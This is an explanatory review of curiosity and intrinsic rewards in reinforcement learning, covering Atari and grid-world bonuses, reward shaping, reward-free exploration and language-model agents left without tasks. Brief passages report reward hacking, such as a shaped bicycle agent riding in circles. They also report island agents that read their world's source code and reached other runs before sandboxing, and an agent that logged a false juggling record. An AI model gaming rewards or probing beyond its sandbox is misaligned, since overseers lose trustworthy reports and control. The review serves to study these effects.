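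An easier test would keep the game and change its scoring rules. As Song and colleagues noted, new rules would not change how an agent trained without the score plays. Researchers could therefore hide the score display, record the agent's play, and rescore the recordings under thousands of invented rules. The corridor and tree examples suggest that curiosity should beat random play under most rules that award points once for reaching a hard-to-reach place, whoever wrote them, but do poorly under rules that reward repeating one particular thing. If the results matched this prediction, the original designers would deserve less of the credit for the overlap between novelty and progress. The useful question about a new environment would then be whether its goals require reaching new situations or returning to known ones.

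### What happens when curiosity joins a task

If novelty can occur without progress, adding a curiosity reward to a specified one should help in some environments and hurt in others. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) found roughly this pattern in Atari games in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added several intrinsic rewards to the game score, using the same learning algorithm and 200 million frames of play each time. For comparison, they also trained an agent that had no bonus and occasionally took a random action.

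The bonuses clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which the researchers had tuned them. In most of the other hard-exploration games, agents with bonuses did no better than the simple agent. In easier games, a bonus for rarely seen screens lowered the score in every game except Seaquest, while random network distillation and prediction-error curiosity only matched the simple agent. Where points are easy to find, an agent gains little from a second reward that directs it elsewhere.

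Scores alone don't show how an agent's behavior changes. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) studied these changes in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds in which the agent earns a reward only for completing the task. They added three kinds of bonus: one for reaching rarely visited states, one for keeping the agent's choice of actions random, and one for prediction error. They mostly chose maps that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they could compare its behavior with and without one.

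In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. On the smaller map, two of ten runs without a bonus never learned to do this, while the bonuses for rare states and for prediction error made learning faster and more reliable. On the larger map, only agents with the rare-state bonus ever succeeded, in four of ten runs.

In FourRooms, by contrast, all three bonuses lowered the average reward, even though a goal and starting position that change every episode would seem to favor exploration. Maps of where the agents spent their time suggest why. The agent without a bonus learned to go from room to room looking for the goal, while those with the randomness and prediction-error bonuses spent much of their time wandering inside rooms.

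The researchers also measured how much each agent's use of the grid differed from that of the agent without a bonus. On their scale, 0 means two agents divide their time among the squares in the same way, and 2 means they never use the same square. Halving the number gives the share of time spent differently.

| Bonus | DoorKey (small) | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
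| Rare states | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Random actions | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

With the random-action bonus in FourRooms, for example, the agent spent 42% of its time in different places. These numbers measure how much behavior changed, and a change can be an improvement. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, the agent without a bonus never found an efficient route, and the prediction-error agent differed from it partly because it played better. The random-action agent differed even more, and it seemed to ignore the blue door. Two agents trained in the same way would also differ somewhat, so a small difference is weak evidence that a bonus changed the agent's behavior.

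### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

A designer who adds a bonus can sometimes get a mathematical guarantee that it won't distract the agent. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the basic result. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper use the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. But a move forward followed by a move back now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this forever, so going back and forth earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle with a similar bonus rode in circles around its starting point.

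The remedy is to charge for moving away as much as the bonus pays for moving closer. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and sets the bonus for moving from s to s′ at

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. Going back and forth then costs 2, just as it did before the designer added anything.

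The same cancellation happens on every route. Adding up the discounted bonuses along a route gives

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, except for Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which is only subtracted. (The last term approaches zero on an endless route when γ is below 1, and designers can set the potential of a final state to zero.) Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and whichever policy was best before is still best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any bonus that lacks this form may make a worse policy score highest.

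Curiosity rewards don't have this form as they stand, because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far, not only on its current state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the result to curiosity rewards in tasks that end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion, in which the agent receives its bonuses as usual and then loses their total at the last step. Without discounting, an agent that earned 3, 2 and 1 for entering three new rooms would lose 6 at the end.

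This protects the best policy but can make it harder to find. Forbes and colleagues tried the conversion and two related methods in Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes are long, and none beat the plain bonus. They proposed another method that adjusts the bonus during play, but only when the bonus would change which action is best for the task. An agent using this method beat the plain bonus, but the method relies on estimates of action values that the agent is still learning.

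The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, not to the one an agent reaches in limited training. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested a method related to the conversion on their grid worlds, with the same three bonuses. It made the agent behave more like one trained without a bonus in only 5 of 12 comparisons, although in some of the others the agent found a better route.

For a pure-curiosity agent, the guarantee is empty. According to a corollary in Klassen's slides, a potential-based bonus changes the value of every action a in state s by the same amount:

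new value of (s, a) = old value of (s, a) − Φ(s).

If there is no task reward, all the old values are zero, and the new value of every action is −Φ(s). Opening a door, sitting still and walking in circles are then equally good. The theorem still holds, because every policy was optimal before the bonus and remains optimal with it, but the bonus no longer gives the agent a reason to explore. Forbes and colleagues' method has the same problem, since it too has to keep every optimal action optimal. To make an agent explore without a task, a curiosity reward has to make some behavior better than the rest, and these theorems don't limit which behavior that is.

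## Curiosity as preparation for tasks given later

A curious agent doesn't have to do anything useful while it explores, as long as somebody can later use what it learned. In this weaker version of replacement, the agent gathers experience out of curiosity, and a specified reward then determines how it uses that experience.

How well curiosity prepares an agent for later tasks depends on what the agent keeps from its exploration. It could keep a record of everything that happened, a set of skills, a model of its environment, or copies of its old policies.

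### Exploring before there is a reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts without reward for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and records every state, action and next state. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to compute a good policy from its records without acting again.

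Their algorithm explores by setting targets, such as being in the hall at step 12. It assigns a reward of 1 for hitting the target and 0 otherwise, learns policies that hit it as often as possible, and acts at random once there. After doing this for every combination of state and step, it runs policies picked at random from the collection and counts the outcomes. If the agent pushed a door 200 times and the door opened 150 times, the algorithm estimates a 75% chance that a push will open it. It then plans as if these estimates were the real environment.

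Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, one set of records is enough for every possible reward function. For each one, the agent can find a policy whose expected total reward is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. The owner can even pick the tenth reward after seeing what the first nine led to. Leaving aside logarithms and the effect of episode length, the number of episodes this takes grows as

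S²A/ε²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about SA/ε² episodes, so with 100 states, an agent that doesn't know its reward can need about 100 times as many. No algorithm can avoid this factor if it has to be ready for every reward. To see why, suppose a button sends a robot to one of 100 rooms at random. The robot has to estimate only one probability if the charging room is the only one that will ever earn reward, but all 100 if its owner might reward any set of rooms. Small errors in those estimates can add up, because the owner might reward exactly the rooms whose probabilities the robot overestimated.

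The agent needs less exploration if it prepares for fewer possible rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for N possible rewards that replaces the extra factor S in the amount of exploration needed with log N, which is about 14 for a million rewards. The same paper describes an exploration method by Ménard and colleagues that uses a bonus of 1/n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. This bonus is close to a state-novelty reward, so the theory covers something like the agents in the game experiments.

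The theorem also makes assumptions that would rarely hold for an open-ended agent. It assumes that the environment has a limited number of states and that the agent can tell them apart. Even an 8 × 8 screen with four levels of brightness has 4⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible images, far too many to visit. The theorem also assumes that every episode ends after H steps and returns the agent to the start, which undoes any damage the agent has done.

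Finally, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. This lets the algorithm ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. If even the best policy for reaching a cellar gets there once in a million episodes, ignoring the cellar lowers the expected reward by at most H millionths of a point. But an owner might consider an accident there a million times worse than an uncleared table. With the accident at one end of the 0-to-1 scale, the table would be worth a millionth of a point. To get the table right, the algorithm would then need an ε a million times smaller, and therefore about a trillion times as many episodes.

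### What skills learned without a reward can cover

An agent could instead keep a set of ready-made skills. A common method gives the policy a random label z and rewards it when the states it visits reveal which label it received. The policy might learn to walk left when given one label and jump when given another. Training maximizes the mutual information I(s; z) between states and labels, which makes the method a relative of empowerment rather than a form of curiosity.

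Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine worked out which skills this method can produce in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. For a robot that moves between three rooms, a policy might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a point inside a triangle. The robot's possible policies fill a straight-edged region of that triangle. If the reward depends only on the room, a policy's reward is the average of the three room values, weighted by the time spent in each, so at least one of the best policies is always at a corner of the region.

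Every skill the method learns lies at a corner, and is therefore the best policy for some reward, but the method leaves most corners out. Training pushes the skills as far as possible from their average, and all of them end up equally far from it. In a plane, three points determine a circle, and a fourth corner will normally not lie on it, so a robot with three rooms learns at most three skills. With S states and A actions, the method learns at most S distinct skills, barring coincidences, and adding more labels only produces duplicates, while there can be up to A^S corners. With 10 states and 4 actions, it learns at most 10 skills for as many as 4¹⁰, or about a million, potentially optimal policies.

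The skills have another use, as a starting point for learning. Eysenbach and colleagues scored a starting distribution of states ρ by how badly an agent could do after adapting from it to the worst possible reward:

regret + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ).

Regret is the reward the agent still fails to collect after adapting, ρ* is its distribution of states after adapting, and the KL term penalizes it for moving away from ρ. The average of the learned skills is the best possible starting point by this measure. However, the measure assumes that the agent can directly change how much time it spends in each state, without having to learn which actions lead there. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning idealized.

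A list of skills is thus a poor substitute for knowledge of the environment, because an agent with complete records can work out a new policy for any reward, while an agent with 10 skills can only choose the best one or use them as a starting point for learning. Training can also target the ability to adapt. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained an agent to explore and improve over several episodes, on goals that another part of the system kept at the edge of the agent's abilities. The agent did better on later tasks than agents that learned from scratch or started from skills learned with DIAYN, a method of the kind Eysenbach and colleagues analyzed.

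### Twenty-four objectives in one agent

Experiments on preparation follow the same two phases. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of twelve simulated movement tasks, in which agents first trained on an intrinsic reward and then received a task reward. None of the eight methods tested solved it. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal results using an agent with a world model, a learned simulation of its environment in which it can try out actions. But the paper also warned that the environment hardly changes between the two phases, which makes the benchmark easier for such an agent.

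In a much broader comparison, Keller and colleagues put 24 intrinsic objectives into the same agent, DreamerV3, which trains its policies on imagined 15-step sequences inside its world model. Each objective could influence the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. In most experiments, they also varied whether the model represents observations by reconstructing them, by predicting a compressed version of the next one, or by matching a compressed version of the current one.

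The main tests used a standard set of 25 control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run, and Craftax Classic. In the control tasks, the agent sensed its own joints and explored for a million steps. In Craftax Classic, it saw only images and explored for five million steps.

Craftax Classic is a faster version of Crafter, the game in which Lidayan and colleagues compared people with agents. The game has 22 achievements and gives 1 point the first time the player unlocks each one in an episode, with small adjustments for health. Many achievements depend on others. Hafner (2021) explains in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Making the iron pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron, and the furnace requires stone, which the player can only mine with a wooden pickaxe.

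Keller and colleagues measured preparation in two ways. In the zero-shot test, they evaluated a task policy before the agent had practiced the task. In the few-shot test, they kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced everything specific to the task with untrained networks. They trained these networks for 5,000 updates without new experience, and then the agent practiced the task for 200,000 steps with the walker or 500,000 in Craftax.

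Many objectives produced agents that matched task-trained agents in the zero-shot test on the control tasks. The summary score averages only the middle half of the results, so it can hide failures on the hardest tasks. In Craftax, the best objective reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score, and many objectives that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks no longer did. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to Craftax's long chains of dependent achievements, which require more planning and memory than moving a body does.

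After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the best agent scored 15.8 out of 22 achievements, compared with 5.9 for an agent that had practiced equally long without exploring first. An agent learning from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps, roughly six times as many, to reach 15.8.

That comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. For a single task, exploring first took 5.5 million steps in total, while learning from scratch took 3.1 million. If every later task saved the same 2.6 million steps, exploring first would take fewer steps overall from the second task onward. It could also be worthwhile for a single task if nobody knows yet what the task will be, or if scoring the agent's behavior is expensive. Exploring first matters less where the agent can gather task experience quickly. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the specified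 reward alone for a billion steps in less than an hour on one graphics processor, and the agent averaged 90% of the maximum reward.

### Which objective prepared the agent best

Curiosity was the strongest of Keller and colleagues' three families overall, but the best objective changed with the setting. The table gives few-shot results for ten objectives, averaged over nine settings: the walker with joint sensors, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with three kinds of world model. The gain is the difference in score from learning from scratch, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score.

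| Objective | What it mainly rewards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | States unlike earlier ones | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | States new both to the episode and to the agent's lifetime | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | States new to the agent's lifetime | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | Outcomes on which several models disagree | 19.8% |
| MAX | The same, with models that predict probabilities | 18.0% |
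| Vanilla Curiosity | Prediction error | 17.7% |
| ICM | Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | 12.8% |
| CIG | Disagreement not already covered earlier in the same sequence | 10.7% |
| C-TeC | Futures that are hard to anticipate from the present | 0.8% |
| APT | States unlike earlier ones | −1.7% |

The top three all reward unfamiliar states, so strictly they are state-novelty rewards, although Keller and colleagues class two of them as curiosity. Their result is therefore weaker evidence for rewarding surprise than readers might assume from the label "curiosity". Proto-RL and APT reward nearly the same thing but ranked at opposite ends, so details such as how the agent compares two states can matter more than the principle behind a reward.

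*From Curiosity to Competence* also found that results depended on the setting. In small grid worlds, agents trained on state novelty or information gain did best on later tasks when the world was predictable, while those trained on empowerment did better when it was partly random.

An objective that makes an agent behave impressively may still prepare it poorly for later tasks. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent trained on C-TeC alone unlocked more achievements in Craftax Classic than agents trained on random network distillation or ICM. But in few-shot tests by Keller and colleagues, their own version of C-TeC gained almost nothing on average, although the walker settings account for two-thirds of that average.

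The reverse can happen too. In Hafner's original Crafter tests, an agent rewarded for disagreement between models scored 2.1% on a measure of how many achievements it unlocked and how often. Random play scored 1.6%, the best agent with a task reward 10%, and human experts about 50%. Curiosity achieved almost nothing by this measure, but disagreement is still among the better objectives in the table, because an agent that makes a pickaxe once and then stops still leaves a record of how to make one.

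Too much preparation can impair later learning. When Keller and colleagues trained the Craftax task policy for longer inside the finished world model, its zero-shot score improved up to 50,000 updates, but the policy then learned less from real practice. At 500,000 updates, the zero-shot benefit was gone and later learning suffered badly. The researchers suspect that the model is accurate for familiar situations but poor for the steps needed to progress, so a policy that trains in it for too long becomes locked into what is familiar.

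### Where the task reward enters

Keller and colleagues let the agent receive the task reward during exploration and use it to train a reward predictor and a task policy. They prevented both from influencing the world model or the exploring policy, so the task did not affect exploration. "Zero-shot" here means that the agent had never pursued the task, though it had received information about it.

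In Jin and colleagues' set-up, the owner provides a complete reward function, whereas Keller and colleagues' agent has to work out the reward from examples in its own experience. If it never made an iron pickaxe while exploring, it has no example showing that iron pickaxes earn a point. A low score can therefore mean that the agent didn't learn how the world works, or that it never came across what people value.

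In their simulated kitchen, the objectives prepared the agent for some tasks much better than others. With random network distillation, the agent learned to operate the microwave every time. None of the 24 objectives prepared it for the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL had any success with the bottom burner, with a 20% success rate.

People also use the task reward when they choose the objective. The Craftax experiments tested 72 combinations of objective and world model, and the experimenters could identify the best only by looking at task scores. The top score out of 72 will also tend to be partly due to luck. Someone preparing an agent for an unknown task would have to choose without those scores, so the median objective may predict their results better than the best one.

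### Behaviors that appear and disappear

Curiosity can also produce useful behavior during training, and that behavior might be worth saving. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes each, with prediction error as the only reward. One was an arm with a three-fingered gripper and two cubes in a bin, and the other was a small humanoid with 20 joints.

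In one run, the arm first pushed the cubes around, then learned to pick them up more easily by pushing them up the bin's sloping walls. By about 25,000 episodes it could lift a cube without using the slope. From around 40,000 it carried cubes out of the work area, at 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began trying to move both cubes at once. The humanoid spent its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance, helped by a rule that ended the episode when it was about to fall. It later stood on one foot, caught itself when falling backward and learned to sit down.

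None of these behaviors lasted. According to *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, DeepMind's blog post about the experiments, the reward for a behavior shrinks as the robot repeats it, so training shifts the policy toward something less familiar. This keeps the robot exploring, but because one network produces all the behavior, the new skill overwrites the old one.

As a remedy, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. To test the copies, they trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five of them, picked at random from one stage of the curiosity-driven run. Copies from the first 10,000 episodes helped less than later ones. With copies from the next two stages, between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes, the new policy learned about as fast as one trained with a hand-designed series of easier rewards for reaching and moving the cube.

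This is good evidence that curious play can replace some of the work of designing practice tasks. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen tasks, because the arm had already lifted the red cube while exploring. The new policy had to recover that skill rather than combine old skills into a new one, such as stacking.

### Who decides what to keep

Each curious run produced about 1,000 saved policies, and picking among them at random works only for behaviors that last. The arm lifted cubes consistently between about 20,000 and 35,000 episodes. If the skill existed only then, five policies picked at random would include it 56% of the time. For a behavior that lasted 1,000 episodes, the chance would be 5%. Groth and colleagues improved the odds by picking from particular stages, but someone who didn't yet know the task couldn't tell which stage to choose.

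A score could sort the copies, but someone would have to write it. The experimenters' scores for reaching, lifting and walking gave no credit for balancing a cube on its corner or sitting down. They noticed those behaviors by watching. They conclude that how to tell useful skills from useless ones remains an open question, especially for an agent that never stops learning.

Diversity is one criterion for choosing skills without a task, but Eysenbach and colleagues showed a limit on how much a set of diverse skills can cover. Keeping experience instead of skills postpones the choice of what matters, because the agent can make it using the later reward. Storage is finite, though, so the agent must still choose what to keep. Keller and colleagues' agent explored Craftax for five million steps and could store 500,000 of them. Its world model also learned from earlier steps, but the model has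 limited capacity and can forget too.

An open-ended agent has to decide which skills to keep before it is given a task. Suppose a household robot has room for one more skill and has learned both to carry a full cup without spilling and to balance an empty cup on its rim. If it keeps whichever skill still earns more curiosity reward, it may well keep the balancing. To choose the carrying, it needs some information about what its owner is likely to ask for.

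## Language-model agents left without a task

A household robot choosing which skill to keep needs some idea of what people are likely to ask for. A language model already has some idea, because it learned from a huge amount of human writing. Researchers can therefore give a language-model agent neither a task nor a curiosity reward and see what it does, which would have been pointless with the Atari agents. They have also trained language models on problems and scores that the models produce themselves.

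### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT gave a simulated body to Claude Code, a coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. Thirteen copies each spent 30 hours alone on identical islands that had no score. Each island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which was called the Spire. Each agent received a text description of every object's position and size, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

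A separate program started each session with the word "Begin." Whenever the agent ended its turn, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, the program cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island, but it kept the agent's own files, mainly a log of what the agent had done and notes on what it had learned. The underlying model never changed, so the agent could carry what it learned past a reset only in those files.

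The agents built towers, threw cubes through the ring as if playing basketball, and bowled with the rock. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire. They developed different habits despite starting the same way. Agent 12 drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its records to avoid repeats, and never stepped onto a platform.

Some of the activity resembled research. Agent 9 noticed that cubes thrown during a jump flew much higher, and guessed that they inherited the thrower's speed. It tested this by throwing a cube on the way down, and the cube rose less than usual, as predicted. Agent 10 tried to set a juggling record, though nobody had asked it to, and logged 50 rounds. It then realized that they had taken 2.4 seconds, less than a single throw needs to come back down. Its program had been grabbing the cubes just after releasing them. The agent canceled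 the record and tried again under stricter rules.

Cloos and colleagues found that without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The experiment therefore shows that a language-model agent can find things to do for an hour at a time and build on its notes, but not that it has a drive that lasts without resets. In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the source code of their world or found other runs and interacted with them, so the researchers blocked access to everything except the island.

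### What the agents had learned

The researchers then gave each experienced agent four tasks, with one hour and a fresh island for each. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to 13 copies with empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
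| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to discover that the rock creates extra cubes when it hits something hard enough. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this, and at least one fresh copy did during its hour.

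The experienced agents had 30 extra hours of activity, regardless of who chose how they spent them. The experiment had no group that spent the same time on assigned exercises, and such a group might have done as well or better. The experiment shows that undirected activity can produce useful knowledge, much as curiosity-driven exploration did for agents with world models, but it does not show that free choice is the best way to get that knowledge.

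To test whether this knowledge was stored in the notes, the researchers picked three agents and erased every mention of one belief from each agent's files. They ran the edited and original versions five times on every task. Without its notes on the rock, Agent 2 built two towers instead of six, and its other scores did not change. Without its notes on throwing during a jump, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. However, it put more objects there in the task that allowed climbing, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

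Without being asked, an AI system that wrote the simulator's code had added a rule that made throwing during a jump work. The researchers had not known about the rule, but at least six agents discovered it.

Agent 7 had mistakenly written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing was better. Deleting this belief raised the agent's score for the tallest column. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifted it by only about two centimeters, and had advised itself not to waste time on climbing. Such a belief is hard to correct because an agent that holds it stops trying the action that would disprove it.

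### Where the interests came from

The set-up did not compute a curiosity reward, but it gave the agents a description of themselves in a file called SOUL.md, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The researchers ran five more agents without this file or most of the other instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The five agents still had the message telling them to continue, and memory templates that prompted them to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them. The comparison also marked only whether each agent had recorded each item on a fixed list of 20 activities and techniques, so an agent that built one tower would get the same mark as one that built towers for ten hours.

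Changing the model had a larger effect. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 were given the same description of themselves as curious, but they did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The coding assistant differed as well as the model, but the result suggests that the agents' interests came largely from what the model had learned before being placed on the island.

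Much of that came from human writing. The agents arranged cubes as Orion, a Christmas tree and the hands of a clock, none of which they had seen on the island. An agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to prefer Orion to a random heap of cubes, and might prefer the heap if it is harder to predict. Human writing gives a language model examples of what counts as a game, a record or an experiment worth doing. This is a written version of the background knowledge that human players brought to Crafter.

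Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorized examples cannot fully explain the behavior, because the agents learned facts about a world that did not exist when the model was trained. The agents' interests could still have come from human writing. An agent could get the idea of bowling from that writing and still have to try it on the island to learn what happens when the rock hits the cubes.

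Reward may also have shaped the agents' interests. After training a model on text, developers commonly use reinforcement learning to reward good answers, as judged by human feedback or other measures. A model rewarded for finishing tasks might keep inventing tasks when it has none. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning could show how much this matters, but the island study did not make that comparison.

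Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that language-model agents are not intrinsically motivated because they work only on external inputs and cannot refuse to respond. The repeated message on the island is such an input, although some agents answered it with a single dot and did nothing else. They also argue that intrinsic motivation requires an interest in the activity itself, which they connect to consciousness. Watching an agent build towers cannot show whether it has that interest.

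Whatever the answer, an agent that chooses tasks because they interest it may choose useless ones. Agent 12's drawings are a harmless example, since the agent became good at arranging cubes but never learned to climb.

### Changing the prompt in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026) tested the effect of instructions on agents that had to find food or starve. Each run began with 20 agents on a grid, all using a smaller language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The agents lived for at most 100 steps and could produce offspring and leave written notes for others to read and revise.

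The researchers compared three endings for the agents' instructions. One version had no motivational text. A minimal version told agents they had no set goal and could choose their own, such as exploring, surviving or cooperating. A creative version told them they were driven by a desire to create and innovate. The table gives averages over five runs of up to 3,000 steps.

| Motivational text | Notes per agent | Steps before the population died out or the run ended |
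|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1,590 |
| Minimal | 5.31 | 1,671 |
| Creative | 9.62 | 108 |

With the creative prompt, the average population lasted barely longer than its founders could live. The agents wrote a great deal but seldom looked for food or reproduced. Without any motivational text, populations lasted almost as long as with the minimal prompt, but each agent wrote less than half as much.

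The instructions had a large effect in TerraLingua, but removing them made no clear difference on the island. The models, worlds and measurements all differed. TerraLingua measured how much agents produced, while the island comparison counted how many kinds of activity they tried. The island agents without SOUL.md could therefore have been much less active and still have tried as many kinds of activity.

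*TerraLingua* also shows why novelty is a poor measure of open-ended progress. Another language model scored the novelty of each note and traced which notes built on earlier ones. When agents had plentiful food and a longer memory, 1.06% of their notes received a high novelty score, compared with 0.21% in the standard set-up. But the longest chain of notes building on one another averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the standard set-up. Novelty can therefore rise while agents build less on earlier work, and the paper compares this kind of novelty to the noisy TV.

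The scores also relied on human writing, since the judge was a language model. It gave the maximum score of 5 to "Hello, I'm alive!", a note from the first step of a run. A formula based only on the agents' experience would have given no basis for rating that note above the first mention of a food location.

### Problems a model sets for itself

The agents on the island and in TerraLingua learned by writing things down. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model itself on problems it had invented. As proposer, the model writes a small programming problem, and as solver, the same model tries to answer it. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer.

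| Type of problem | What the solver receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output |
| Abduction | A program and an output | An input that produces that output |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples |

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that succeed:

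r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver never solves (s = 0) or always solves (s = 1). Otherwise the reward is 1 − s, which is 0.5 for a problem solved half the time and 0.875 for one solved once in eight attempts. The aim is to favor problems from which the solver can learn, so this reward is related to learning progress. But it is highest for problems that the solver rarely solves, whereas a related method, R-Zero, gives the highest reward when the solver's confidence is about 50%.

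The formula uses the solver's success rate to estimate how much it could learn, but does not measure whether it learns anything. Suppose a program puts its input through a calculation too long for the solver to follow and returns a number from 1 to 8. A solver that guesses will be right one time in eight. With eight attempts per problem, the proposer would earn about 0.53 on average, slightly more than for a problem the solver can actually solve half the time. Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, which removes most programs with random outputs. This program would pass because it always gives the same output. It would act as a noisy TV as long as the solver could not learn the calculation.

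On standard tests, the method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already specialized in code, from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. The resulting overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. In mathematics alone, however, the best model trained on selected problems scored higher, at 45.8. Training on selected problems also did better among models based on Llama 3.1 8B, with an overall average of 20.5 against 19.2 for the method.

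The "zero" refers to the problems used in this stage of training. The model had already learned from human text and code, which affected the results. The code-specialized version gained 15.2 points in mathematics, compared with 10.9 for the general version of the same size.

People also chose the three types of problem, banned packages that could harm the computer, set penalties for badly formatted answers, and used Python to define which answers were correct. The model chose problems within those limits. The interpreter could check an answer but not the reasoning behind it. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama version occasionally produced worrying chains of thought, which they call an "uh-oh moment."

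### Rewarding a model's own confidence

Other methods also do without the answer checker. Some reward a model for assigning high probabilities to the words it writes. Others have the model answer a question many times and reward each answer that agrees with the majority. These rewards are intrinsic, because nobody supplies the right answer, but they are close to the opposite of curiosity, since they are highest when the model has the least doubt. A model can also become more confident without observing anything new.

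He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why this works at first. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training ran to its optimum with the majority answer held fixed, the new probability would be

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how freely training lets the model change. With k = 2, a probability of 60% becomes 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Whether the answer is correct does not enter the calculation. If the majority is usually right, training makes the model more reliable. If it is wrong, training makes the model repeat the same mistake more consistently.

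He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training with majority voting matched or beat training on the correct answers in three tests. With more training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the training settings delayed this collapse but rarely prevented it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

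They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence in the words it wrote. Its most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased its confidence in its original answer.

The reward formula affected how training failed. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words favored very short answers, since every extra word makes the product smaller. Averaging the model's uncertainty across words encouraged repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that confidence rewards also gradually shortened answers and removed extended reasoning in programming tasks, in models of three sizes. Answers stayed about the same length under GRPO, the standard training method used for comparison.

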